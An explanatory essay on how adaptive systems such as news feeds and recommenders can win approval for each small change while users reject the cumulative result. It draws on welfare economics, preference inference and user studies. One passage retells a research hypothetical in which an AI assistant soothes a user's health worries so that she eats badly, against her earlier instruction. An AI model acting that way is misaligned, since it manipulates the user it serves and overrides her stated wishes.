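# Approving each step but not the result: stepwise and reflective endorsement in systems that shape preferences

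## What it means to approve each step but not the result

An adaptive system changes what it offers a person in response to that person's behaviour or feedback. Examples include news feeds, music and video recommenders, and chatbots that keep information about their users. People use these systems one item or conversation at a time, and mostly judge them that way too. Over time, these items and conversations add up to a diet of news, a set of habits, and sometimes a change of taste. A person can approve of each item or conversation and still reject the cumulative result.

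Suppose that in January about half of what a news app shows a reader is long reporting on foreign affairs, the courts and her city council. Each week the app changes the mix slightly based on what she opened the week before, and each Sunday it asks her whether the new mix was better than the last one, about as good, or worse. She never answers "worse". By December the app shows her mostly feuds between politicians, crime stories and short clips. When she compares a December week with a January week, she rejects the December mix.

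The pattern is older than software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well, in cases such as self-destructive addiction. In the essay *Opting* (1984–85), the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit used "drifting" to describe people who know they are making decisions but don't notice that any of them is big. They slide into careers or marriages this way, and see only in retrospect which steps mattered.

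Small steps are not a problem in themselves. In the same essay, Ullmann-Margalit recommended them to people who face a life-changing choice. A couple can live together before marrying, for example, and someone considering a permanent teaching post in a foreign country can teach there for a term first. People who follow this advice can turn back, and they know what the steps are leading up to. The news reader can also turn back in any week, but she doesn't know what her weekly steps are leading up to.

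### Definitions and notation

Stepwise endorsement means approving each interaction when it happens, by the standards the person has at that moment. Reflective endorsement means approving the whole sequence and its result after considering them together. The gap arises when a person approves every interaction as it happens but rejects the whole on reflection.

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let x₀ be the state of things in January, including the app's mix, and let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ be the states after each weekly change, so that n is 52 for a full year. Let θₜ be the reader's evaluative state in week t, meaning everything about her at that time that settles how she judges options. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the same letter and count beliefs and emotions under it as well as preferences. With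 ≽ for "is at least as good as", stepwise endorsement of the year is:

xₜ₊₁ ≽ xₜ, judged from θₜ, for every t from 0 to n − 1.

Each comparison covers one week's move and uses that week's θ as the standard, θ₀ for the first move and θ₁ for the second. No one ever compares x₅₂ with x₀.

Reflective endorsement has a different object, the trajectory τ = (x₀, θ₀, x₁, θ₁, …, xₙ, θₙ), which includes what happened to the reader as well as what happened to the app. It also needs something to compare τ with. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, measure a person's dissatisfaction with a trajectory by whether that person would prefer a readily available revision of it. The word "available" matters, since the reader might prefer a year with a flawless newspaper that nobody publishes, and that is no complaint against the app. So let τ′ be a realistic alternative, such as a year in which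 the app left the January mix alone. Reflective endorsement is then:

τ ≽ τ′, judged from J.

The formula is incomplete until we specify who J is. J could be the earlier reader (θ₀), the later reader (θₙ), or an idealized reader with fuller information and time to think. Kanwal and Tran choose the later reader and point out that this makes the verdict depend on the date. Someone who endorses the year in December may not endorse it in March.

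Whether a person endorses a result can depend on whether they judge it by their earlier or later preferences. Carroll and Foote's paper, which builds a formal model of changing preferences, opens with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she endorses what happened, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

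Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a case with the same structure. A man hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he chose rightly, and then, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Many people will side with the earlier Alice but with the later father, which suggests that we can't make it a general rule to trust either the earlier or the later person. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe of their own examples that telling a new story about the same mathematics can make objectionable influence look desirable.

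### Three sources of the gap

The reader's Sunday answers and her December verdict could disagree for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Suppose first that her preferences stay fixed and small losses accumulate. Say each week's change adds 1 point to her enjoyment and takes 2 points from her grasp of public affairs, and she cares about the two equally. She cannot notice a fall in her grasp of less than 5 points, so every Sunday she sees only the gain and approves. Over 52 weeks she gains 52 points of enjoyment and loses 104 points of grasp, and when she compares December with January she sees that she has lost more than she gained. Her preferences are the same when she approves each week's change and when she rejects the result. This could not happen if she noticed every difference and ranked the combinations of enjoyment and grasp consistently, because 52 judgements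 that each week was at least as good as the one before would make December at least as good as January. Philosophers study an extreme version in the puzzle of the self-torturer, who accepts a payment for each imperceptible increase in pain.

In a second version of the story, the reader's choices in the moment differ from her considered judgement. She answers the app's question late on Sunday, tired, with a funny clip still on the screen. Had she compared the two weekly mixes on Monday morning, she would have marked many of the changes as worse. Two layers of the same person already disagree in the third week of January, even if nothing accumulates and her wants stay the same. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four such layers (short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values) and cite a large body of research on people who, judged by their own plans, give too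 much weight to immediate rewards. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call it a "guilty pleasure" when someone enjoys a film and wishes they did not.

The remaining possibility is that the steps change what she wants. In January, stories about political feuds bore her. The app adds one a week, she learns who the people involved are, and by summer she would choose these stories even with a clear head on a Monday morning. She approves each step sincerely and after consideration, but each one moves her preferences, θₜ, a little further from her original preferences, θ₀. By December she may well like a mix of stories that she would have rejected in January, and any objection she still has would be to having become someone who likes it.

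That last attitude is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Meta-preferences matter because a change in preferences isn't harmful in itself. The same app might have given her a lasting love of chess columns, and she might be grateful. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis of a recommender's effects cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, and that the only way to do so is to learn the user's meta-preferences. Causal analysis is still useful for estimating the app's influence. Some of the reader's change would have happened anyway, in an election year for instance, so the estimate requires a baseline of how her preferences would have developed without the app.

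The three explanations predict different answers to questions that someone could put to her:

| What produces the gap | Careful judgement of one week's change | January reader, shown the December mix | December reader, looking back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small costs accumulate | Approves; the cost is too small to notice | Rejects | Rejects |
| Momentary choice departs from considered judgement | Often rejects | Rejects, once she thinks about it | Rejects, once she thinks about it |
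| The steps change what she wants | Approves | Rejects | May like the mix, and may still reject how she came to like it |

A survey of regrets in December would detect the first two cases but could miss the third. It also couldn't distinguish the first two from each other, because that requires careful judgements made in the middle of the year. In real lives the three probably mix. For example, a person might say "yes" in February because they are tired, and doing so might help form the taste that makes their "yes" in August sincere.

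### The reverse case

The opposite pattern is just as common. Someone who learns the violin may dislike nearly every practice session and be glad, years later, to play. The trajectory passes the reflective test, at least in the later player's judgment, even though most of the steps fail the stepwise one. Kanwal and Tran allow for this, noting that people may ultimately affirm actions that felt like sacrifices at the time.

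All three explanations also apply in this direction. The gain from one session is too small to hear. The pupil's reluctance at five o'clock conflicts with a considered wish to play. And practice changes how the pupil hears music, so pieces that meant little at the start become worth the effort. An app could do the same by giving the news reader one demanding report a week on a subject she finds dull, until she is pleased to understand it by December. A system that dropped whatever she disliked in the moment would stop sending the reports before then.

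The pupil's discomfort during practice is therefore poor evidence of harm. The pupil's later gladness doesn't prove that the practice was beneficial either, because ten years of it helped form the person who now approves of it, much as the assistant helped form the contented Alice. Whether it was worthwhile also depends on what else the pupil might have done with the hours.

### Revealed, stated and idealized preferences

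The violin pupil who practises every day and complains every day gives an observer conflicting evidence about what they prefer. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a study of how far AI agents should defer to their users' attitudes to risk, distinguishes revealed preferences, which best explain what a person does, from stated preferences, which the person reports. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) adds idealized preferences, which the person would have under better conditions, typically full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time.

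The news reader has all three kinds of preference. She opens the feuds first and stays with them longest, so her revealed preference is for feuds. If someone asks her in June what she wants from the news, she says she wants more about the city council. Nobody can observe what she would want if she knew exactly how each mix would affect her and had a free week to think about it.

The distinction between stated and revealed preferences does not match the distinction between steps and wholes. The reader's Sunday ratings are stated preferences about individual steps, while cancelling the app in December would reveal a preference about the whole year. So replacing clicks with questions is not enough to close the gap, because much depends on when users are asked and what they are asked about. Some recent proposals focus on this problem. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking users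 of language models for a judgement on the spot and again once the consequences are visible. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note, describes feeds that would learn from ratings given a few days after reading and from occasional longer interviews, but acknowledges that people may struggle to say in hindsight which items were useful to them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that platforms serve users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations" and treats the settings users choose for themselves as the best evidence of these, though only a fraction of users ever change them.

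When different kinds of preference conflict, a designer cannot serve them all. If the reader's clicks favour a feud and her June answer favours the council, the app must still choose which to put at the top of the page, and either order serves one preference at the expense of the other. A system's alignment target is what its designers build it to serve. A team that trains on clicks because those are the data it has is also choosing a target.

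More data will not remove the need for this choice. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that many different sets of preferences fit the same observed behaviour, and that picking one may require controversial assumptions about how rational people are. The reader might spend an hour on the feuds because they love them or because they cannot stop reading. Idealizing preferences also requires judgements. Franklin and colleagues observe that the conditions for idealizing are themselves meta-preferences, since some people feel that their truest wants emerge when they are emotional, not when they are calm. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that most research on recommender systems justifies recommendations as satisfying preferences without a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

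There are four competing views about the right target. The first is that approval at each step matters most. The second is that systems should ask people what they want and act on the answers. The third is that systems should serve what people would want on reflection. The fourth is that designers or institutions should limit or govern a system's influence on how preferences form.

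## The view that approval at each step is what counts

On this view, the news reader has no grounds for complaint against the app. It offered her a change each week, she never called one worse, and nobody had a better right than she did to decide what she should read. The app should also respect her objection in December by changing course from then on, but the objection doesn't turn her earlier answers into mistakes.

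The main argument for the view is that it respects the person who chooses. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2013) compares personal choices to votes. A ballot counts whatever led the voter to mark it that way, and he argues that a free society should treat other personal decisions similarly. This is a serious reply to anyone who dismisses the reader's August "yes" because the app helped to form the taste behind it. Her parents, teachers and earlier newspapers helped to form her January tastes, and if outside influence were enough to disqualify a preference, she would have none left. But the voting booth keeps other people from pressuring the voter, and von Weizsäcker wants a similar "decision box" around personal choices. The reader's answers lack that protection, because the app records what she chooses and uses it to select what she sees next.

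Supporters of the view also distrust outsiders who claim to know better. The app's designers may believe that the reader would be happier with more council reports. They may be right, but they may also be mistaking their own tastes for hers, or have something to sell. Requiring her approval limits the damage they can do.

Finally, choices are easy to observe, which is a large part of the view's appeal to engineers. They can record what the reader opened, whereas her considered judgement of the year is hard to obtain and arrives late. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating recommender systems treats behaviour, such as click rates, as the ground truth about satisfaction.

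### Reading preferences from choices

The theory behind this practice comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who showed in the 1930s and 1940s how to derive a consumer's preferences from purchases. A shopper who buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B reveals a preference for A. The strong axiom of revealed preference requires that these preferences never form a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. When the axiom holds, economists can construct, from her purchases alone, a single ranking of baskets that accounts for everything she buys.

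The ranking describes her behaviour. To use it as a standard for what is good for her, we must also assume that her choices express her preferences and that she is better off when she gets what she prefers. Economists have extended the first assumption even to harmful habits, in the theory of rational addiction.

Experiments in psychology and economics have made that assumption hard to keep by showing that people choose differently when irrelevant details of the situation change. Thoma (2020) asks how economists can then measure welfare while keeping their anti-paternalist ideal. A common answer is to treat the inconsistent choices as errors and reconstruct what the person would have chosen after reasoning correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this approach for picturing a human being as a rational agent inside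 a psychological shell. An economist who applied it to the news reader would discount her tiredness and the funny clip on the screen, and expect to find her real ranking of feuds and council reports underneath. Perhaps she has no such ranking. Her moods and the order of the items may be part of how she comes to want one story more than another, in which case an expert who announces her "true" preference has supplied it.

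*The Econ within or the Econ above* answers the psychological complaint against purification by basing the idea on structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes with one another, which doesn't require a hidden agent who reasons perfectly. A practical complaint remains, because the reader could make her attitudes coherent by giving up either the feuds or the wish to read less about them, and coherence alone doesn't favour either.

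In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposes to stop relying on preferences altogether and to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people's preferences are coherent. He models an exchange economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational, and shows that it satisfies the criterion in equilibrium. Godden, in a review of Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*, explains that the underlying idea is that people are responsible agents who each have reason to want more opportunity.

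This position is stronger than trust in clicks and requires more of the app. The reader lost no opportunity if the January mix stayed one tap away all year, but she lost one if the app withdrew it, even though she approved every change. Being able to leave may still not be enough. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction that still takes too little from psychology, and questions Sugden's reliance on a person's subjective sense of agency. The news reader, for example, could have left in any week, yet in December she may not recognise the year as something she did.

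### Von Weizsäcker's theory of improvement

Sugden gives up trying to rank outcomes by people's preferences, but von Weizsäcker wants to keep doing so even though preferences change with experience. He compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He suggests that the rod might still be useful to someone who knew how its length varied, so he looks for a law of preference change under which a series of approved steps amounts to progress.

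In his theory, a person's preferences depend on what that person has consumed. Let ρ(x) be the evaluative state that someone settles into after living with x for long enough. In the simplest version, people adapt fully to each option before the next choice, so θₜ = ρ(xₜ). With ≻ for "is better than", preferences are adaptive in his sense if, for any two options x and y:

if y ≻ x, judged from ρ(x), then y ≻ x, judged from ρ(y).

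In his example, someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. People lean towards what they have, so anything good enough to overcome that bias will look at least as good once the bias works in its favour. Fixed preferences are a special case. (Other writers, including Jon Elster, use "adaptive preferences" for the "sour grapes" of people who stop wanting what they cannot get. The two ideas are related, but only the formal condition matters here.)

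An improvement sequence is a series of options in which someone used to each option prefers the next. This is stepwise endorsement with a definite preference at every step. Von Weizsäcker uses such sequences to compare options that people rank differently depending on what they are used to. For example, people may prefer whichever of A and B they are used to. If small approved steps lead from A to B and none lead back, he thinks B is in a certain sense superior. The proposal would fail if approved steps could lead in a circle, because A would then be superior to itself.

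A simple example shows why a bias towards the present option prevents circles. Give every news mix x a fixed value v(x), and let the reader add a bonus b to whichever mix she has now. She accepts a move from x to y only if

v(y) > v(x) + b.

If b is 1 and the January mix is worth 10, the first mix she accepts must be worth more than 11, the next more than 12, and the mix she has after n moves more than 10 + n. She can never return to the January mix, because she would have to accept a mix worth less than the one she has.

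If b is instead −1, familiarity lowers a mix's rating by one point, which represents a taste for novelty. Suppose politics is worth 10, crime 9.5 and short clips 9. A reader used to politics rates it at 9 and accepts crime at 9.5. Once she is used to crime, she rates it at 8.5 and accepts clips at 9. Once she is used to clips, she rates them at 8 and accepts politics at 10. She has approved three changes and is back where she started. She could also end up worse off. If the app kept finding new mixes, each worth half a point less than the last, she would approve every one, and after twenty steps her mix would be worth 10 points less than the one she started with.

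Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls such preferences "anti-adaptive" and accepts that someone with them can go through a cycle of changes without real improvement. He doesn't count every liking for variety as a counterexample. People who alternate between meat and fish have a stable preference for a varied diet, which shows over a week but not in a single meal. A reader who wants a change from politics on Tuesday likewise has a stable preference for variety. Whether her preferences are adaptive therefore depends partly on the period over which we measure them.

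The general argument against circles resembles the bonus example. Let U(x; θ) be the utility of x to someone in state θ, and suppose that every option rates highest with people who are used to it. Along an improvement sequence,

U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ …

Each "<" marks a step the person approves, and each "≤" marks the effect of getting used to the result. Utility after adaptation rises with every step, so the sequence cannot return to its start.

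This short proof compares utilities across different preferences, which economists usually avoid. Without such comparisons, adaptive preferences do not rule out a cycle of approved steps, as von Weizsäcker shows with three options. Someone used to A ranks them B, A, C. Someone used to B ranks them C, B, A, and someone used to C ranks them A, C, B. These preferences meet the definition of adaptive, yet the approved steps run from A to B to C and back to A.

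His first theorem rules this out by adding conditions. Preferences must be continuous, so that small changes in the options or in the person never reverse a strict preference. A basket with more of every good must always be better. A regularity condition limits how preferences formed by different histories can differ. With more than two goods, it also requires that a person can replace any approved detour with a more direct approved route. Under these conditions, adaptive preferences imply that improvement sequences never circle. The conditions fit groceries better than news, because more of everything is not obviously better for someone with half an hour to read. Von Weizsäcker also notes that his earlier proof does not carry over to goods that come only in whole units, as news stories do.

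The second theorem is a converse of the first. Suppose that improvement sequences are never circular and that a person with a given budget always ends up with the same basket, whatever her initial preferences. If preferences are also continuous and more is better, then her preferences are adaptive, and there is a single function V, independent of past consumption, such that V(y) > V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. In the proof, von Weizsäcker returns to Samuelson, showing that the person's long-run purchases, after her tastes have adjusted to prices, satisfy the strong axiom. Economists could therefore infer a fixed ranking from her behaviour even though her preferences change.

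If all the conditions held, an app that made only changes the reader approved could never lower V. But V need not agree with her January judgement. Suppose she rates a mix with s feud stories a day at s − 0.2(s − r)², where r is the number she is used to. She then likes feuds more as they become familiar, and resists large changes much more than small ones. In January r is 0. She rates her present mix at 0 and a mix with ten feuds at −10, so she refuses the jump. If the app adds one story at a time and lets her get used to each, every step gains 1 point and loses 0.2, so she accepts all ten. Her preferences are adaptive, and the approved steps cannot form a cycle. On the theory's ranking, ten feuds are better than none, although she rejected that mix in January.

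This happens because V compares how content people are after they have adapted. When von Weizsäcker puts utilities on a common scale, V(x) equals U(x; ρ(x)), the rating of x by someone already used to it. By that measure, Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating badly, may have done well.

### The Improvement Axiom

The theorems establish which options a person can reach by approved steps. To conclude that these options are better, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people who expect that improvement sequences never lead back to the start prefer such a sequence to staying put, given the same starting point and initial preferences. They prefer it even though they know that their preferences will change along the way. He considers this a rather weak assumption, well supported by everyday life, and in the 2005 paper he describes it as a minimal meta-preference.

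In the notation for trajectories, with τ for the sequence and τ′ for staying put, the axiom is:

if xₜ₊₁ ≻ xₜ, judged from ρ(xₜ), at every step, then τ ≻ τ′, judged from ρ(x₀).

The first half of the axiom is stepwise endorsement, and the second half is reflective endorsement by the earlier person, with no change as the alternative. So the axiom assumes that the earlier person cannot approve each step without also approving the result. Someone who doubts that approved steps add up to an approved whole has no reason to accept the axiom, and the theorems don't independently support it, because they concern only where steps can lead.

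The axiom has some merit when people have little idea how they will change, because trusting their future approval may then be more sensible than refusing to change. It is harder to accept when they can foresee the change and object to it, as Alice did when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. Von Weizsäcker motivates the axiom with rising income, which almost anyone would choose over constant income whatever it did to their tastes. But a person with a higher income can usually keep what she had and add to it, while in a half-hour of news, covering another feud means leaving something else out. He extends the claim to this kind of case, holding that changes which result from new tastes within a constant budget must also count as improvements, but that is much less obvious.

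The economist Christoph Vanberg raises related objections in a published comment, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*. He points out that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference, since people now compare whole sequences, while elsewhere in the theory they compare options available at one time. He finds the axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco, although preferences for all three seem to be adaptive. He also identifies an unstated assumption that an economist may call a sequence's endpoint better than its beginning while the person disagrees, which doesn't follow from the person preferring the sequence to staying put.

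That assumption could undermine the respect for choice that the theory started from. If V shows which option is truly better, then a reader who refuses to jump to ten feuds a day is wrong about her own interests, and Vanberg warns that a policymaker could use this reasoning to force the jump. His alternative is "choice individualism", the view that individuals should decide for themselves, whether or not anyone can say which option is truly better. This view requires neither adaptive preferences nor the theorems, but it gives up any claim that the December mix is an improvement.

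### Stopping short of something better

A series of approved steps can also stop before it reaches the best result. Von Weizsäcker admits that where a person ends up may depend on the preferences she started with, contrary to an assumption of his second theorem. In that case she can settle at a local optimum, an option that is better than those close to it but not the best she could afford. A route of approved steps to something better may exist in theory, but its early stages would exceed her budget. The news reader is limited by time instead of money. She might come to love court reporting if she had a free month to learn how the courts work, but no change within her usual half-hour looks worthwhile. The violin pupil's unpleasant first years of practice are a similar barrier.

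He expects such cases to be common. In politics, his example is health care. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own system, and he suspects that two of the three countries would be better off with another. In commerce, he rejects the idea that preferences are genuine before an advertisement and distorted after it, and he praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have rejected in advance, relying on tastes to change. But he thinks advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people at an inferior local optimum that they would otherwise have left, or moves their starting preferences so that they settle there. His main example is cigarettes, since a smoker may lack the willpower to follow the path out of smoking.

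This concession matters for adaptive systems because an app could shift a reader's tastes slightly in her first week, after which every step she approved would lead to the inferior outcome. By von Weizsäcker's own test, that shift might justify intervention. But a record of her approvals would not show the problem, because the test requires knowing where she would have ended up without the shift and how the two outcomes compare.

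### What choices cannot settle

Even a single choice is harder to interpret than the case for observability implies. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a hidden reward function R and a hidden planner p. The reward function records how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, where p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy.

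Suppose the reader always opens the feud first. She may value feuds and pick what she values most, she may dislike them and reliably pick what she values least, or she may value nothing in the app and open feuds whatever the rewards. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. Watching her longer doesn't help tell them apart, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict everything she does.

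Their main result is that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and find that all three accounts are about as simple as any account can be. Any sensible account also has a counterpart that is nearly as simple, with the planner and the reward function both reversed. The realistic account, in which the reader wants some things and makes certain kinds of mistake in pursuing them, is probably more complex than all three, because it has to specify the mistakes. A wrong guess can serve the reader badly. Without assumptions about her rationality, whatever a system does for her, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the system falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

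In one of the three accounts, a person values exactly what she does and always picks what she values most at that moment, so she never makes a mistake. An app that treats clicks as an accurate measure of satisfaction assumes this account, but the clicks would look the same if it were false. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable conduct. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, so the result is no reason to give up on inferring what people want. Models of engagement that separate impulses from considered wants also rely on such assumptions. Replacing clicks with the reader's Sunday answers does not remove the need for them, because answering a question is also behaviour, and someone has to assume that she answers sincerely and competently.

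Choice individualists can reply that they never meant to infer anything from people's choices. They let people choose without asking why. That works well for a shop with fixed shelves. But a feed has to put one of thousands of stories at the top before the reader chooses anything, and respect for her choices doesn't determine which one. If its designers rank stories by what she is likely to want, they need a theory of what her past choices meant.

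This is why Khosrowi and Beck's criticism concerns more than the quality of the data. They argue that researchers who justify recommendations as satisfying preferences are making a claim about welfare, and that these researchers have supported it by loosely invoking economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. They also doubt whether the systems hold real information about the preferences that matter for welfare. They propose that researchers from different disciplines work together to repair the foundations.

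A company could instead drop the claim about welfare and defend its feed purely as a service that gives people what they choose. It would then owe users real alternatives, including an easy way back to what they had before. It could no longer cite their clicks as evidence that the feed had made them better off.

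## The view that systems should ask people what they want

The news reader's clicks don't show whether she opens stories about feuds because she loves them or because she can't stop. She could probably tell the app if it asked. On this view, a system should ask people what they want and act on their answers when those conflict with their behaviour.

Ekstrand and Willemsen gave an early statement of this view in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016). They objected that builders of recommender systems had come to rely on users' behaviour and ignore what users said when the two disagreed. In one example, taken from a talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix, the company judged its recommendations by whether people watched films, which could not distinguish viewers who got something out of the service from those who were addicted to it.

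Ekstrand and Willemsen suggest two possible reasons why users say one thing and do another. Users may not understand their own desires, in which case behaviour is the better guide. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour will reinforce what they want to stop. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that users sometimes don't know what they want, but they want designers to consider users' stated wishes alongside behavioural data, especially when the aim is to change a habit, such as eating badly or reading posts only to be annoyed by them.

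*Recommended Selves* (2026) goes further and argues that behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences, which are a kind of meta-preference, so a recommender that respected them would almost have to ask. This is a little too strong, because someone who installs an app to block the news after ten o'clock reveals a meta-preference. But most people never do anything like that, and a log of clicks would not record it if they did.

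The view also assumes that people know their own tastes well enough to report them. Psychologists have often found that people predict their own enjoyment badly, but *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people predicted their own film ratings better overall than recommender models did. MovieLens, a film recommendation site, asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for better models that the researchers trained. Adding a member's prediction to the models' other inputs cut the error by 26%. On old films with many ratings, however, the models did at least as well as people.

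So people know things about their tastes that their records don't include. But the members were predicting how much they would enjoy one film, and someone who does this well may still be unable to foresee how a year of films will change her. The members also ignored 98.8% of the prompts.

### Three questions a system can ask

The news app could ask an item question ("Was this story good?"), a pattern question ("Is this the mix of news you want?") or a meta-preference question ("What would you like to want from the news?").

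The item question only has the reader put her stepwise endorsement into words. If she enjoys each feud, she will say so, and a year of honest answers will contain no sign of her December verdict. The app's Sunday question mentions the mix, but it has the same weakness because it compares xₜ₊₁ only with xₜ.

A pattern question asks her to compare xₜ with something further away, such as the January mix x₀. She can miss small weekly losses because she doesn't notice a fall of less than 5 points in her grasp of public affairs. Over three weeks, though, she loses 6 points of grasp and gains only 3 of enjoyment, so comparing her current mix with the one from three weeks ago would show her the loss. A well-designed pattern question could therefore expose the problem before the end of January. The wording matters, because "Are you happy with your feed?" doesn't mention an earlier mix, and she may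 answer it by thinking of last week.

Pattern questions work less well when the steps change what a person wants. The reader in the earlier example would have refused a jump to ten feuds a day in January but accepted the increase one feud at a time. By the same formula, once she is used to ten, she rates them at 10 and a return to none at −20. If the app shows her the January and December mixes in December, she will choose the December mix.

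Asking about her meta-preferences can reveal this change because she then judges her possible evaluative states, θ, as well as the news. In January the app could ask whether she would like to become someone who enjoys ten feuds a day, and she could say no. In December she might say that she enjoys them but wishes she didn't. Her meta-preferences may also have changed by then, so there is good reason to ask early and keep the answer.

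### Experiments with feeds built on people's answers

The largest studies have asked about single items. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

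Users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, and they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the engagement ranking kept people on the platform longer. Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets that user had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement timeline, mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

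What people say they want isn't necessarily a wiser choice than what they click on, because people can deliberately want one-sided news. The study also covers a single moment, and about half of the tweets available for the third timeline came from the engagement ranking, so it can't show what a feed would become after a year of following people's answers.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their general values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and compared these with the values expressed in posts. The users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with those that the "For You" feed amplified. Their likes and reposts also matched their values fairly well, but their replies did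 so much less, perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. According to documentation that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

The data on individual behaviour are limited (961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people), and Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has tested the explanation causally. If the explanation is right, though, part of the apparent conflict between what people say they want and what they do is a conflict between different kinds of behaviour. A platform could reduce that part by giving replies less weight, without asking users what they want.

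Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, went beyond asking and tested recommendations based on the answers. They first had 898 people rate how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 articles, and trained models to predict both ratings. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the articles, and each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Depending on the group, it was the article the person would most actually want to read, the one they would most ideally want to read, or a random choice. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed:

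| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All participants read their article whether or not they had chosen it, so the later ratings don't come only from people who were keen to read it. The results resemble the violin pupil's case on a small scale, in that people enjoy something less and approve of it more. They also show that an item question can be more demanding than "Was this good?", because "ideally" invites people to say what they would like to want.

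Still, each person read only one article on one occasion. The researchers picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings differed so much, so ordinary news would probably show smaller effects. Participants also reported feeling better off, which doesn't establish that they were.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies questions about patterns in what people watch. It describes a browser extension of the same name for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and while they watch, the extension asks whether borderline videos fit the description. The extension also periodically summarises what they have been watching and suggests new preferences for them to consider. To carry out their wishes, it removes and inserts videos, and simulates views and likes to shift YouTube's own recommendations.

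Eight people used Compass for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days, while seven used a version in which they had to open a settings page to revise their preferences or realign the feed. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other seven people made one refinement in total, an average of 0.14. One of the seven forgot the system existed. Videos matching what people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it.

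The study is very small, and Barua and colleagues recruited the participants through personal connections and word of mouth. It is good evidence that people neglect a settings page and will answer questions that appear in the feed. It is weaker evidence on whether reflection improved the feed, because Compass also adjusted recommendations automatically, far more often than people in the other group adjusted theirs by hand. Compass users did not differ significantly from the others in how well spent they thought their time was.

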